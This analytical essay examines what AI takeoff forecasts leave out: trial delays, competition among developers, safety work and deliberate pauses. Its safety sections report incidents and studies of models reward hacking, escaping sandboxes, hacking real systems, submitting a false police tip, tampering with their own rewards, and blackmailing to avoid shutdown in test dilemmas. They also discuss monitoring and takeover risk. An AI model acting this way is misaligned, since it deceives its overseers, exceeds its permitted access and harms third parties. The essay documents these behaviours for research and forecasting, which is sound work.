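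Researchers can shorten some of the waiting by recruiting more patients. Suppose a trial needs to record 400 heart attacks to compare a drug with a placebo, and 2% of patients have one each year. This would take two years with 10,000 patients and six months with 40,000. AI could help find and monitor patients, though they would still have to agree to take part.

Adding patients to a one-year trial can't reveal what a drug does after five years. Researchers sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as blood pressure, but they need to know that it predicts the outcome they care about. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives, until a trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. An accurate enough simulation of the body might replace some long trials, but researchers would need results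 from long trials to know whether to trust it.

These waits delay AI's impact on medicine, but they may not delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI. It only has to match the best human experts, who don't know the results of unfinished trials either. These experts learn from reading and from the limited number of trials they can work on in a career. AI that learned as efficiently could use the records of past trials, provided companies gave it access to the unpublished ones.

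If AI had to learn by trial and error, the delay would be much longer. A thousand three-year trials run in parallel would still take three years, and testing whether the AI had learned from them would take another three. Even AI that learned efficiently would eventually need new results to go far beyond what human experts know, so slow trials might delay superintelligence in medicine more than they delay AI that matches today's experts.

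## One modelled developer standing in for many

A three-year drug trial takes three years no matter how many AI companies need its results. Other limits on progress depend on how many companies do the research and how much they learn from each other. None of the three main models can show these effects, because each simulates either one developer or a whole world that acts as a single developer.

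### Whom each model represents

In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, inputs and outputs are totals for the world economy, and the biggest training run determines what AI can do. Software research goes into one worldwide pool, so whoever carries out that training run can in effect use every algorithm anyone has found. World totals suit Davidson's aim in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which is to measure the collective abilities of all AI systems.

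The AI Futures Model includes only the leading project and has no competitors in its equations, although the modellers expect there to be some. In their *AI 2027* scenario, the other American companies are three to nine months behind, and Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected no real company to get as far ahead as the fictional leader.

In GATE, a single planner invests on everyone's behalf. According to *GATE*, Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid potentially arbitrary assumptions about market structure, and left simulations of other market structures for later. Even with the optional R&D wedge there is still only one planner, so the model leaves out developers repeating each other's experiments.

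### Divided chips and repeated experiments

If four companies each owned a quarter of the chips that a single company would have had, their largest training runs would be a quarter of the size, or 0.6 orders of magnitude smaller. Davidson roughly estimates that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so each level of AI would arrive about 14 months later. But the 20% and 100% milestones would be delayed equally, so takeoff would last just as long unless the companies' shares changed along the way.

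Duplicated research does more to lengthen takeoff, because it slows software progress throughout. Four secretive companies may each spend a month finding out that the same idea doesn't work. Davidson's parallelisation penalty accounts for some of this waste by raising research effort to a power, 0.7 by default, so twice the effort produces 1.6 times the progress.

Kannegieter, in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, argued for a much harsher penalty because he thought that a technology so lucrative and so important to national security would attract many competitors doing the same work, and that a boom would draw in investors who couldn't tell good projects from bad. Lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation in the model from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who tried other settings found a delay of two or three years.

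The commenter also objected that secretive competitors and ill-informed investors are normal in many fields. Kannegieter accepted that these conditions aren't unique to AI, but still expected the hype to waste more money than usual. In any case, an exponent of 0.1 seems too low, because it implies that a thousand times the effort would only double the rate of progress. That is close to assuming that nobody can speed up research at all.

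A single exponent also treats all added effort alike, whether or not it duplicates other work. If AI writes a researcher's code, she may get twice as much done without repeating anyone else's experiments. Another commenter pointed out that AI researchers could share what they learn almost instantly, which would make them more like one giant researcher than a crowd. That would reduce duplicated work inside a company, but competing companies would still hide results from each other.

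### Four developers instead of one

A simple example shows how leaks and extra investment can offset the waste. Suppose progress rises with the square root of research input, and that one developer with all the world's inputs moves at speed 1. If *n* equal developers share those inputs, and a fraction *s* of each one's work leaks to the others, each moves at

speed = √(*I* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*)/*n*)

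Here *I* is total investment relative to the single-developer case. At *I* = 1, four developers that share nothing each have a quarter of the inputs and progress at 0.5 times the single developer's speed. If half of each rival's work leaks, each developer has its own 0.25 plus 0.125 from each of three rivals, which totals 0.625 and raises its speed to 0.79. With that leakage, a 60% rise in total investment (*I* = 1.6) brings all four back to the single developer's speed.

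| Developers | Speed if nothing leaks | Speed if half leaks | Investment that restores speed 1 if half leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.33 times |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1.8 times |

Rivalry could plausibly produce such a rise, since a company that fears losing the market may spend more than it would without competitors. Rivalry could also produce a larger or smaller rise.

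Several developers also make progress harder to stop. If a lone developer shuts down, progress stops with it. If one of the four shuts down and its chips and staff go unused, the other three slow only from 0.79 to 0.71. If the three divide up its chips and staff, they actually speed up slightly, to 0.82, because each now has more of its own research and less is hidden from it. (An agreement among all four to slow down would be another matter.)

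In the example, leaks arrive immediately and take no work to use, whereas real imitators need time and compute to reproduce a result. Every leaked finding is new to the company that receives it, although in practice it may already have made the same discovery. The example also assumes that the developers are equal in size and that AI doesn't speed up anyone's research. These simplifications mostly understate the losses from competition.

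In one respect, though, modelling many developers as one can understate the speed of progress. Real developers try different approaches, and the state of the art depends on whichever does best. Four companies with independent ideas might find a good one sooner than a single company that put all its resources into its director's favourite idea.

### How close the competitors are

If little leaked between companies, those with fewer chips should fall steadily behind. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate a gap of about four months between the best American and Chinese models. It suspected the real gap was larger, because a four-month gap would have meant that a Chinese company already had a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which seemed false.

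Comparisons over longer periods find a longer lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). But a percentage difference between scores doesn't show how long the gap would take to close, so this figure is of little use for modelling takeoff.

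The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is another measure of how quickly advances spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In autumn 2026 the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity. These are narrower tests, so they don't show that the overall lag had grown.

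Even the four-month figure depends on how one measures the lag. Epoch AI reports that the same lag averaged eight points on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Public tests may also understate how far followers lag, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. Impressions are even less reliable. In February 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and many people on social media called it a cut-price Opus, according to Fast Company Middle East. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5 scored almost nine points lower than Opus 4.6 and about the same as OpenAI's o3, which was then ten months old.

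Still, a lag of seven or even ten months is surprisingly short given the difference in resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. By the square-root rule, a company with a tenth of the inputs and no access to anyone else's work would move at about a third of Anthropic's speed and fall another eight months behind every year. Compute isn't the only research input, but followers haven't fallen steadily behind in this way, which suggests that they get much of their progress from others.

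SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes how this happens. A leading company makes a breakthrough, such as models that reason before they answer, and jumps ahead. The others replicate it, and the gap closes until the next breakthrough. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Chinese companies can also build on DeepSeek's work. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports, citing people in the industry, that DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier and the others close the remaining distance with further training.

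Such imitation keeps the followers close but doesn't necessarily speed up the leader. In the four-developer example, leaks speed up progress because they flow in every direction. If they flow only from the leader to the rest, the leader's speed still depends on its own inputs. Short lags are therefore good evidence that ideas spread, but much weaker evidence that competition speeds up the frontier.

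### Do leads reinforce themselves?

The company with the best AI could use it to speed up its research, extending its lead with each new model. So far, leads have not lasted. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. But most of this record comes from before AI could do much research, so it is a poor test of whether leads will last once AI can.

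Google DeepMind's comeback in late 2026 is a better example. Analysts had written the company off, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor use of compute. Tadepalli admits that he had too, because he assumed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's better internal models would keep them ahead. Then Google's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon performed extremely well on benchmarks. Google's results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. Tadepalli concludes that help from AI is not yet critical in deciding who leads.

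Rough arithmetic shows why the return is surprising. If AI lets one company move at twice the old pace and another at only 1.1 times, then every six months the first gains 5.4 months of old-pace progress on the second. A company that is behind could overcome this with more chips or a good idea, but the advantage would have to be large.

But Google may not have been as far behind as it seemed. Tadepalli compares the new models with those public six months earlier, when OpenAI had GPT-5.5 Pro and Google had Gemini 3.5 Flash. Although Flash is Google's line of smaller models, the two were only three points apart on Epoch AI's index. Some of the recovery may therefore come from Google releasing a large model again. Tadepalli also includes Mythos Preview in the comparison and treats it as far ahead of Flash.

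### The models that outsiders can't test

All these comparisons use models that companies have let others test. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published in AI Frontiers, Acharya and Delaney argue that the public increasingly can't use the best systems. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, still months from release, that had performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition. Acharya and Delaney write that a company whose AI speeds up research has a strong incentive not to release it, so the gap between internal and public models could widen.

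In 2026 some companies also began releasing models only to selected organisations. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* gives Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber as examples.

The gap between two companies' internal models depends on how long each waits before releasing them:

internal gap = public gap + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If a follower's public models are four months behind the leader's, and the leader holds its models back for six months before release while the follower holds its own back for one, the follower's internal models are nine months behind the leader's. If the leader held its models back for a year instead, the internal gap would be 15 months.

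Tadepalli accepts that Google probably still has weaker internal models than its rivals, but argues that the closing gap between public models is evidence against one company locking in its lead. This seems right, but the evidence is only as strong as the link between companies' public and internal models, which weakens as internal models become more useful for research. Acharya and Delaney also warn that internal models are tempting targets for theft, which could close a gap very quickly.

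### The race to be first

Rivalry can also affect how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

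Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But if it would have won anyway, which happens 1/*n* of the time, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

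*s* × *e*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A higher µ means more safety, because cutting corners matters less when the teams' capabilities vary widely.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out what happens when teams know more. With µ at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

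| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% |

Knowledge is harmful here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so it takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrow. Public benchmarks give companies this kind of information, and they currently show narrow leads.

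Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, with µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model contains no dates, so it can't show how much time a race would save. If one reads *c* − *s* as speed, though, competition makes development faster. When no team knows its own or any other team's capability, going from two teams to four in the table's example halves the level of safety and raises every team's score by 0.5. This follows directly from the assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, which may be wrong for some safety work. Teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, while real companies can respond to each other for years.

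### Too fast or too slow?

The modellers estimated their parameters from a world that already had competing developers. The data Davidson used to fit the returns to software research reflected whatever duplication and leaks there had been, as does the recent progress to which the AI Futures Project matches its model. Leaving out competitors therefore causes less error than the four-developer example suggests, unless competition changes much during takeoff.

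One such change is a leader pulling away from the rest. In the example with half of all work leaking, 60% of the research a developer uses comes from its rivals. Suppose one developer uses AI to multiply its own research by ten while the others carry on as before. That developer's total input rises from 0.625 to 2.875, and its speed a little more than doubles. A model that credited all past progress to the leader's own work would predict that its speed rises by a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten. That prediction would be correct only if the rivals also multiplied their research by ten and the leaks continued.

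Greater secrecy would have a similar effect. If the leaked share fell from a half to a tenth, each of the four developers would slow from 0.79 to 0.57. A three-year takeoff would then last a little over four years if it depended entirely on software research, and less if some of the progress came from growth in chips.

Other changes would make the models' predicted takeoff too slow. In the example, four companies would speed up by about 26% if they merged, or if each spent 60% more than the modeller had projected because it feared the others. Companies might also save time by taking fewer precautions, as in the race model, but none of the takeoff models includes this.

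Secrecy seems the most likely of these changes, because AI that speeds up research is worth most to a company whose rivals don't have it. The omission probably leads the models to overestimate somewhat the speed of the later stages of takeoff, although a large enough spending race could reverse this. In either case, the example suggests an error of tens of percent, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about how far labour can replace experiment compute.

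The pace of takeoff also affects how many competitors matter. A six-month lag is a tenth of a five-year takeoff but half of a one-year takeoff. Davidson expects a faster takeoff to leave fewer relevant developers and to make one of them more likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Simulating a single developer could therefore be a poor approximation for most of a slow takeoff but a fairly good one for the end of a fast takeoff.

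## Alignment and safety work as a brake and as an input

Safety work affects a developer's speed by varying amounts, but in the race model each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, uses staff and chips that could have gone into making models more capable. Safety tests can hold back a model's training, internal use or release until it passes. But some safety work speeds up progress, because an AI that follows instructions and reports its results honestly is more useful, including to the people building the next one.

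None of the three main takeoff models has a term for alignment or safety work. A user who wants to represent it can only lower another parameter, such as the returns to research. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson lists events whose timing his model can't estimate, such as AI becoming aware of its own situation or superhuman at deception. Those are among the events most likely to make a developer stop and run more tests.

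### What safety work costs

Suppose the rate of progress rises with compute to the power 0.4, and a developer gives a fraction *s* of its compute to safety. Compared with a developer that does no safety work, it moves at

speed = (1 − *s*)^0.4

If *s* is 20%, the speed is 0.8^0.4, or about 0.91, so progress slows by about 9%. A three-year takeoff would last a little over three months longer. Giving up half its compute would slow the developer by only 24%.

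The slowdown is this small because the example moves no researchers to safety work. In Greenblatt's formula, which includes both labour and experiment compute, moving 20% of each to safety slows software progress by the full 20%.

There is little public data on the resources developers devote to safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) provides one estimate. After the company's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI expanded its use of automated monitors that look for signs of dangerous behaviour in a model's actions and reasoning. It estimates that these monitors use about 20% as much compute as the work they monitor.

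If the monitors covered all of OpenAI's research compute, the same chips would support 1/1.2, or 83%, as much research. By the formula above, progress would slow by about 7%. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because the requirement covers only work in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in April. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. In the meantime, Anthropic stopped developing most new product features, which would slow AI's impact more than its capabilities. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

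As with competition, the modellers' data already reflect past safety work, so leaving it out causes an error only if safety's share of resources changes. If a developer raised safety's share of compute from 10% to 30% during takeoff, its progress would be about 10% slower than a forecast based on its past.

### Tests that hold models back

Developers disclosed several safety-related delays in 2026:

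| Date | Developer | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Training of Mythos Preview | Three days of training undone |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| July to August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations | Less than six weeks |
| July to August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
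| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| October | Anthropic | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Began in October |

The February delay followed signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Mythos Preview had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before it learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

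By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real thinking. The company froze all changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. The freeze did not stop training, so it probably delayed the next model by less than a month.

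The summer delays came after the models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and had resumed them by the end of August. It told Axios that it had paused some training to allow time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

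OpenAI's pause was also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run was on hold. According to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI admitted that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but executives did not estimate the total delay.

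In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as attributing most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations. This makes it harder to test how well a model uses the web. Anthropic could still test on copies of websites, but these may not behave like the originals.

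We can't add these delays together to find out how much later the next model arrived, because some overlapped and researchers could do other work during most of them. What a developer holds back matters as much as how long it waits.

Suppose AI has already doubled a company's rate of progress and a new model would raise it to 2.5 times the original pace. If the company stops all research for a month to test the new model, it loses a month. If it instead continues research with the old model during that month, it makes as much progress as it would have made in two months at the original pace, rather than two and a half. Once it starts using the new model, it can make up the missing half month in about six days. If it uses the new model internally and delays only the public release, its research loses little beyond revenue and feedback from customers, but the impact takeoff starts later and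 outsiders know less about what the company has.

A month of tests, like the time needed to retrain a model, probably matters more towards the end of takeoff, when a generation of AI might take only a month to develop. Developers can shorten this delay by automating the tests or running them alongside other work. OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work, which would let its safeguards improve along with its models.

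So far, alignment and safety work has slowed AI progress less than other forces have sped it up. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled covers the year to October 2026, including all of Anthropic's delays up to then. The summer pauses may not have fully affected finished models by that point, but the February and April delays didn't stop progress from accelerating.

### Does safety research advance capabilities?

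Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of safety research that made AI more useful. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly because people can often recognise the behaviour they want even when they can't specify it as a formula.

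In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year it used the same approach for ChatGPT. The method was developed to communicate goals to AI, but it also helped turn a program that continued text into a product people would pay for, and the money and attention that followed went largely into making AI more capable.

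Safety researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback sped up AI development. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that the effect was small because simpler methods, such as training on examples of good answers, would have achieved much of the same result. His critics point to the boom that ChatGPT set off. They think even a few months' delay might have mattered, because alignment researchers would have had longer to work before investment surged.

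A takeoff model doesn't have to settle the dispute over who deserves credit or blame for past progress. Whether or not companies care about safety, they want AI systems that follow instructions, and they have been making them better at it for years, so trends in revenue or coding uplift already include the benefit. Leaving out alignment makes a takeoff model too slow only if alignment research will help more in the future than it has in the past.

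It is also hard to say which research counts as safety work. In a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They combined models' results on standard tests into a single capability score, then compared that score with results on each safety benchmark. More capable models reliably did better on several of the benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, but scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons or hacking.

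A correlation between truthfulness and capability doesn't show that work on truthfulness makes models more capable. A model with more knowledge will give fewer false answers even if nobody has worked on its honesty. For takeoff, benchmark scores that rise with capability suggest problems that developers might overcome without much extra effort, if the benchmarks really measure safety. Scores that fall as capability rises suggest that some precautions will take more effort as AI improves.

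Anthropic's environment freeze shows how closely the two kinds of work can overlap. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and restored them only after fixing them. Some of these faults were dangerous. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments open to cheating, the model tried to break out of its sandbox in simulations and tampered with its own reward. Neither the original model nor the public models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

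But broken tasks also waste training compute, and a model that has learned to chase scores makes a poor research assistant. The freeze may have slowed Anthropic for a few weeks and then made its training more productive for much longer. A takeoff model that counted only the delay would get the direction of the effect wrong if the later gain was larger.

### How far alignment training carries over

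How much work alignment takes also depends on whether a developer has to repeat it for every new use of AI. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trace the Claude 4 models' bad behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. Most of that training consisted of conversations rated with human feedback, none of which involved tool use. It had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent acting on its own.

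The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. These worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much data, even though they were unlike the test. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

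Documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models given identical alignment training ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents.

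If this kind of training carries over widely, alignment might continue to require little effort as AI takes on more jobs. Otherwise, developers will need new safety data for each new kind of work, and may discover the need only after something goes wrong. Kutasov and colleagues' results support the first possibility more than earlier work did, but their experiments used older models and mostly measured behaviour in invented situations.

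The summer's incidents are a reason for caution because they involved newer models. Anthropic later replayed one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, although it acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm. Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Still, the company had been improving its alignment training since before it built these models, and the improvements had not fully carried over to hacking exercises.

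### Checking and rework

Untrustworthy AI slows down research even if it never does anything dramatic. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours. AI can do it in minutes, but she spends two hours checking the result, and one time in five she has to throw it away and do the task herself. On average the task now takes her

2 + (0.2 × 10) = 4 hours

That makes her 2.5 times as fast. A model that produced the same work instantly would speed her up almost no further, because nearly all the remaining time goes on checking and rework.

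Mistakes she misses can waste more time. If one result in 50 contains an error that wastes 50 hours before anyone finds it, each task takes an extra hour on average, and her speedup falls to twofold.

Kokotajlo associates Automated Coder with an uplift of 20. For someone who delegates ten-hour tasks to an AI to reach that figure, checking and rework together could take no more than half an hour per task. If she still had to redo one task in 50 herself, rework would average 12 minutes per task, leaving 18 minutes for checking. She could have a second AI check the work, but only if she trusted that AI.

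Anthropic had the same problem with its training environments. An automated monitor flagged environments, and a person had to decide what to do about each one. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

### If trust improves more slowly than skill

In his August 2026 forecast, Brendan Halstead thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would become the bottleneck for Automated Coder. Epistemics here means how well an AI judges what is true, including whether its own work is correct. An AI with excellent technical skill but poor judgement might write a complicated experiment perfectly and then misread the result, or notice a problem and not mention it.

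Halstead's argument depends on technical skill and trustworthiness being complements, which the CES function can illustrate. Let *T* be technical skill, *A* trustworthiness and ρ = −1, with equal weights. Usefulness is then

*U* = 2/(1/*T* + 1/*A*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that skill doubles every five months and trustworthiness every 15. A forecaster who observes the first 15 months and expects usefulness to keep growing at that rate will be increasingly wrong:

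| Month | Skill | Trustworthiness | Actual usefulness | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 64 | 4 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 45 | 512 | 8 | 16 | 33 |

Usefulness doesn't reach 33 until about month 60, so the forecast is some 15 months too early.

Halstead pointed out that past data on coding uplift should already reflect any slowdown from untrustworthy AI. A programmer who says AI makes her twice as fast has presumably allowed for the time she spends correcting it. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 accounts for this time automatically, because participants' working time included any they spent fixing the models' mistakes. Reducing today's uplift further to account for alignment problems would therefore count the same slowdown twice.

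The table shows why the trend can still mislead. The forecaster's data for the first 15 months are correct and include all the harm that limited trustworthiness had done by then, but they don't show that this harm becomes more important as skill outpaces trustworthiness. Uplift also leaves out burdens on the company rather than the individual, such as compute used for monitoring or a two-week pause in training.

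Halstead gave no separate estimate for this bottleneck. After considering it with several other factors, some of which pointed towards faster progress, he lowered the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

Takeoff models that leave out alignment predict too fast a takeoff if trust in AI's work lags behind its skill, or if safety work takes a growing share of developers' resources and time. Safety work did take a growing share in the summer of 2026, at least for a few weeks, though competition could push developers to cut it instead. An industry-wide or government-led pause would slow progress much more than anything a single developer has tried. The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude delays that developers choose. Time lost because the AI's work is unreliable still counts, since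 developers can't avoid that delay by deciding to trust the AI.

The models would underestimate the speed of takeoff only if alignment improved faster than it has so far and the gains went into research. In the same equation, at month 30 of the example, doubling technical skill would raise usefulness by only 3%, while doubling trustworthiness would raise it by 89%. If alignment becomes the bottleneck, a breakthrough in alignment would speed up takeoff more than almost any advance in raw ability, and companies would have a strong commercial reason to look for one.

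For the period up to Automated Coder, forecasts seem more likely to be too fast than too slow. Past trends already include the ordinary benefits of better-behaved models, but much of the monitoring, stricter security and longer testing began only in 2026. On the evidence so far, the error is small, perhaps a few months over a takeoff of several years, unless trust falls behind capability. Developers could test for this by recording how many hours their researchers spend checking and redoing AI's work for each hour it saves. If that number stopped falling while models kept improving on technical tests, Halstead's bottleneck would have arrived.

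## Deliberate slowdowns and pauses

Developers' pauses in their own work in 2026 lasted weeks, too short to matter much in a forecast that spans years. Takeoff models also leave out much larger slowdowns. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy allows for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for efforts such as delaying deployment by more than six months. He expected superintelligence to follow full automation within about a year "unless we purposefully slow down". The AI Futures Project attaches a similar condition to its dates.

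### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed that the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario, also known as Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that developing superintelligence would then take perhaps a decade instead of one year. The plan would therefore lengthen takeoff as well as timelines.

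The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two governments would enforce the deal without trusting each other. They would first take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and expect to find 98.5% of them. The new and traced chips would all go to licensed data centres, where each side could inspect the other's work.

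The monitoring technology would take another one to two years to develop. An independent study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), gives a slightly less optimistic estimate, concluding that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One verification scheme would need special hardware in each data centre and a shared facility that could check the results without revealing private data.

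Under Plan A, companies would still train and sell AI, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the most gifted people and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment.

The plan doesn't last longer because it assumes any deal will weaken with time. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before they collapsed, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might also build a decisively powerful AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would make dangerous training possible on ever smaller machines, which are easier to hide.

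*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to wait until superintelligence is safe to develop, however long that takes. It accepts that this would give up America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors.

The ceiling is the hardest part of Plan A to model. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how to make computing visible to governments but contains no actual procedures for making decisions. If the two countries disagreed about when to raise the ceiling, readers could not work out from the plan how fast AI would progress.

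### Slowing down one country

The United States could also act alone. After more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop ways to pace AI, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options:

| Option | What companies would have to do | How the government would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | Records of how companies use compute |
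| Compute shares | Use at least 70% of compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research | Auditors inside the companies, and publication of the safety research |
| Older models only | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Auditors who decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a limit, such as 1% a month | Estimates from several outside assessors |

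Under the publication rule, auditors don't have to decide which research is really about safety, because a company that used its safety compute to make models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the results with all its competitors.

The risk cap is the project's ideal, but its effect depends on how long takeoff lasts, so a monthly cap has to be stricter the more it slows companies down. In the post's example, going from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project thinks a cap might reduce this to around 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, three monthly risks of 1% compound to about 42%. If the cap stretched takeoff to 30 months, they would compound to 60%, and staying at 40% would require a cap of about 0.6% a month.

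The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about a year by slowing AI development on its own. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but it thinks Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because they learn so much from American models and algorithms. An international agreement could add years, possibly decades.

### How a limit on compute changes takeoff

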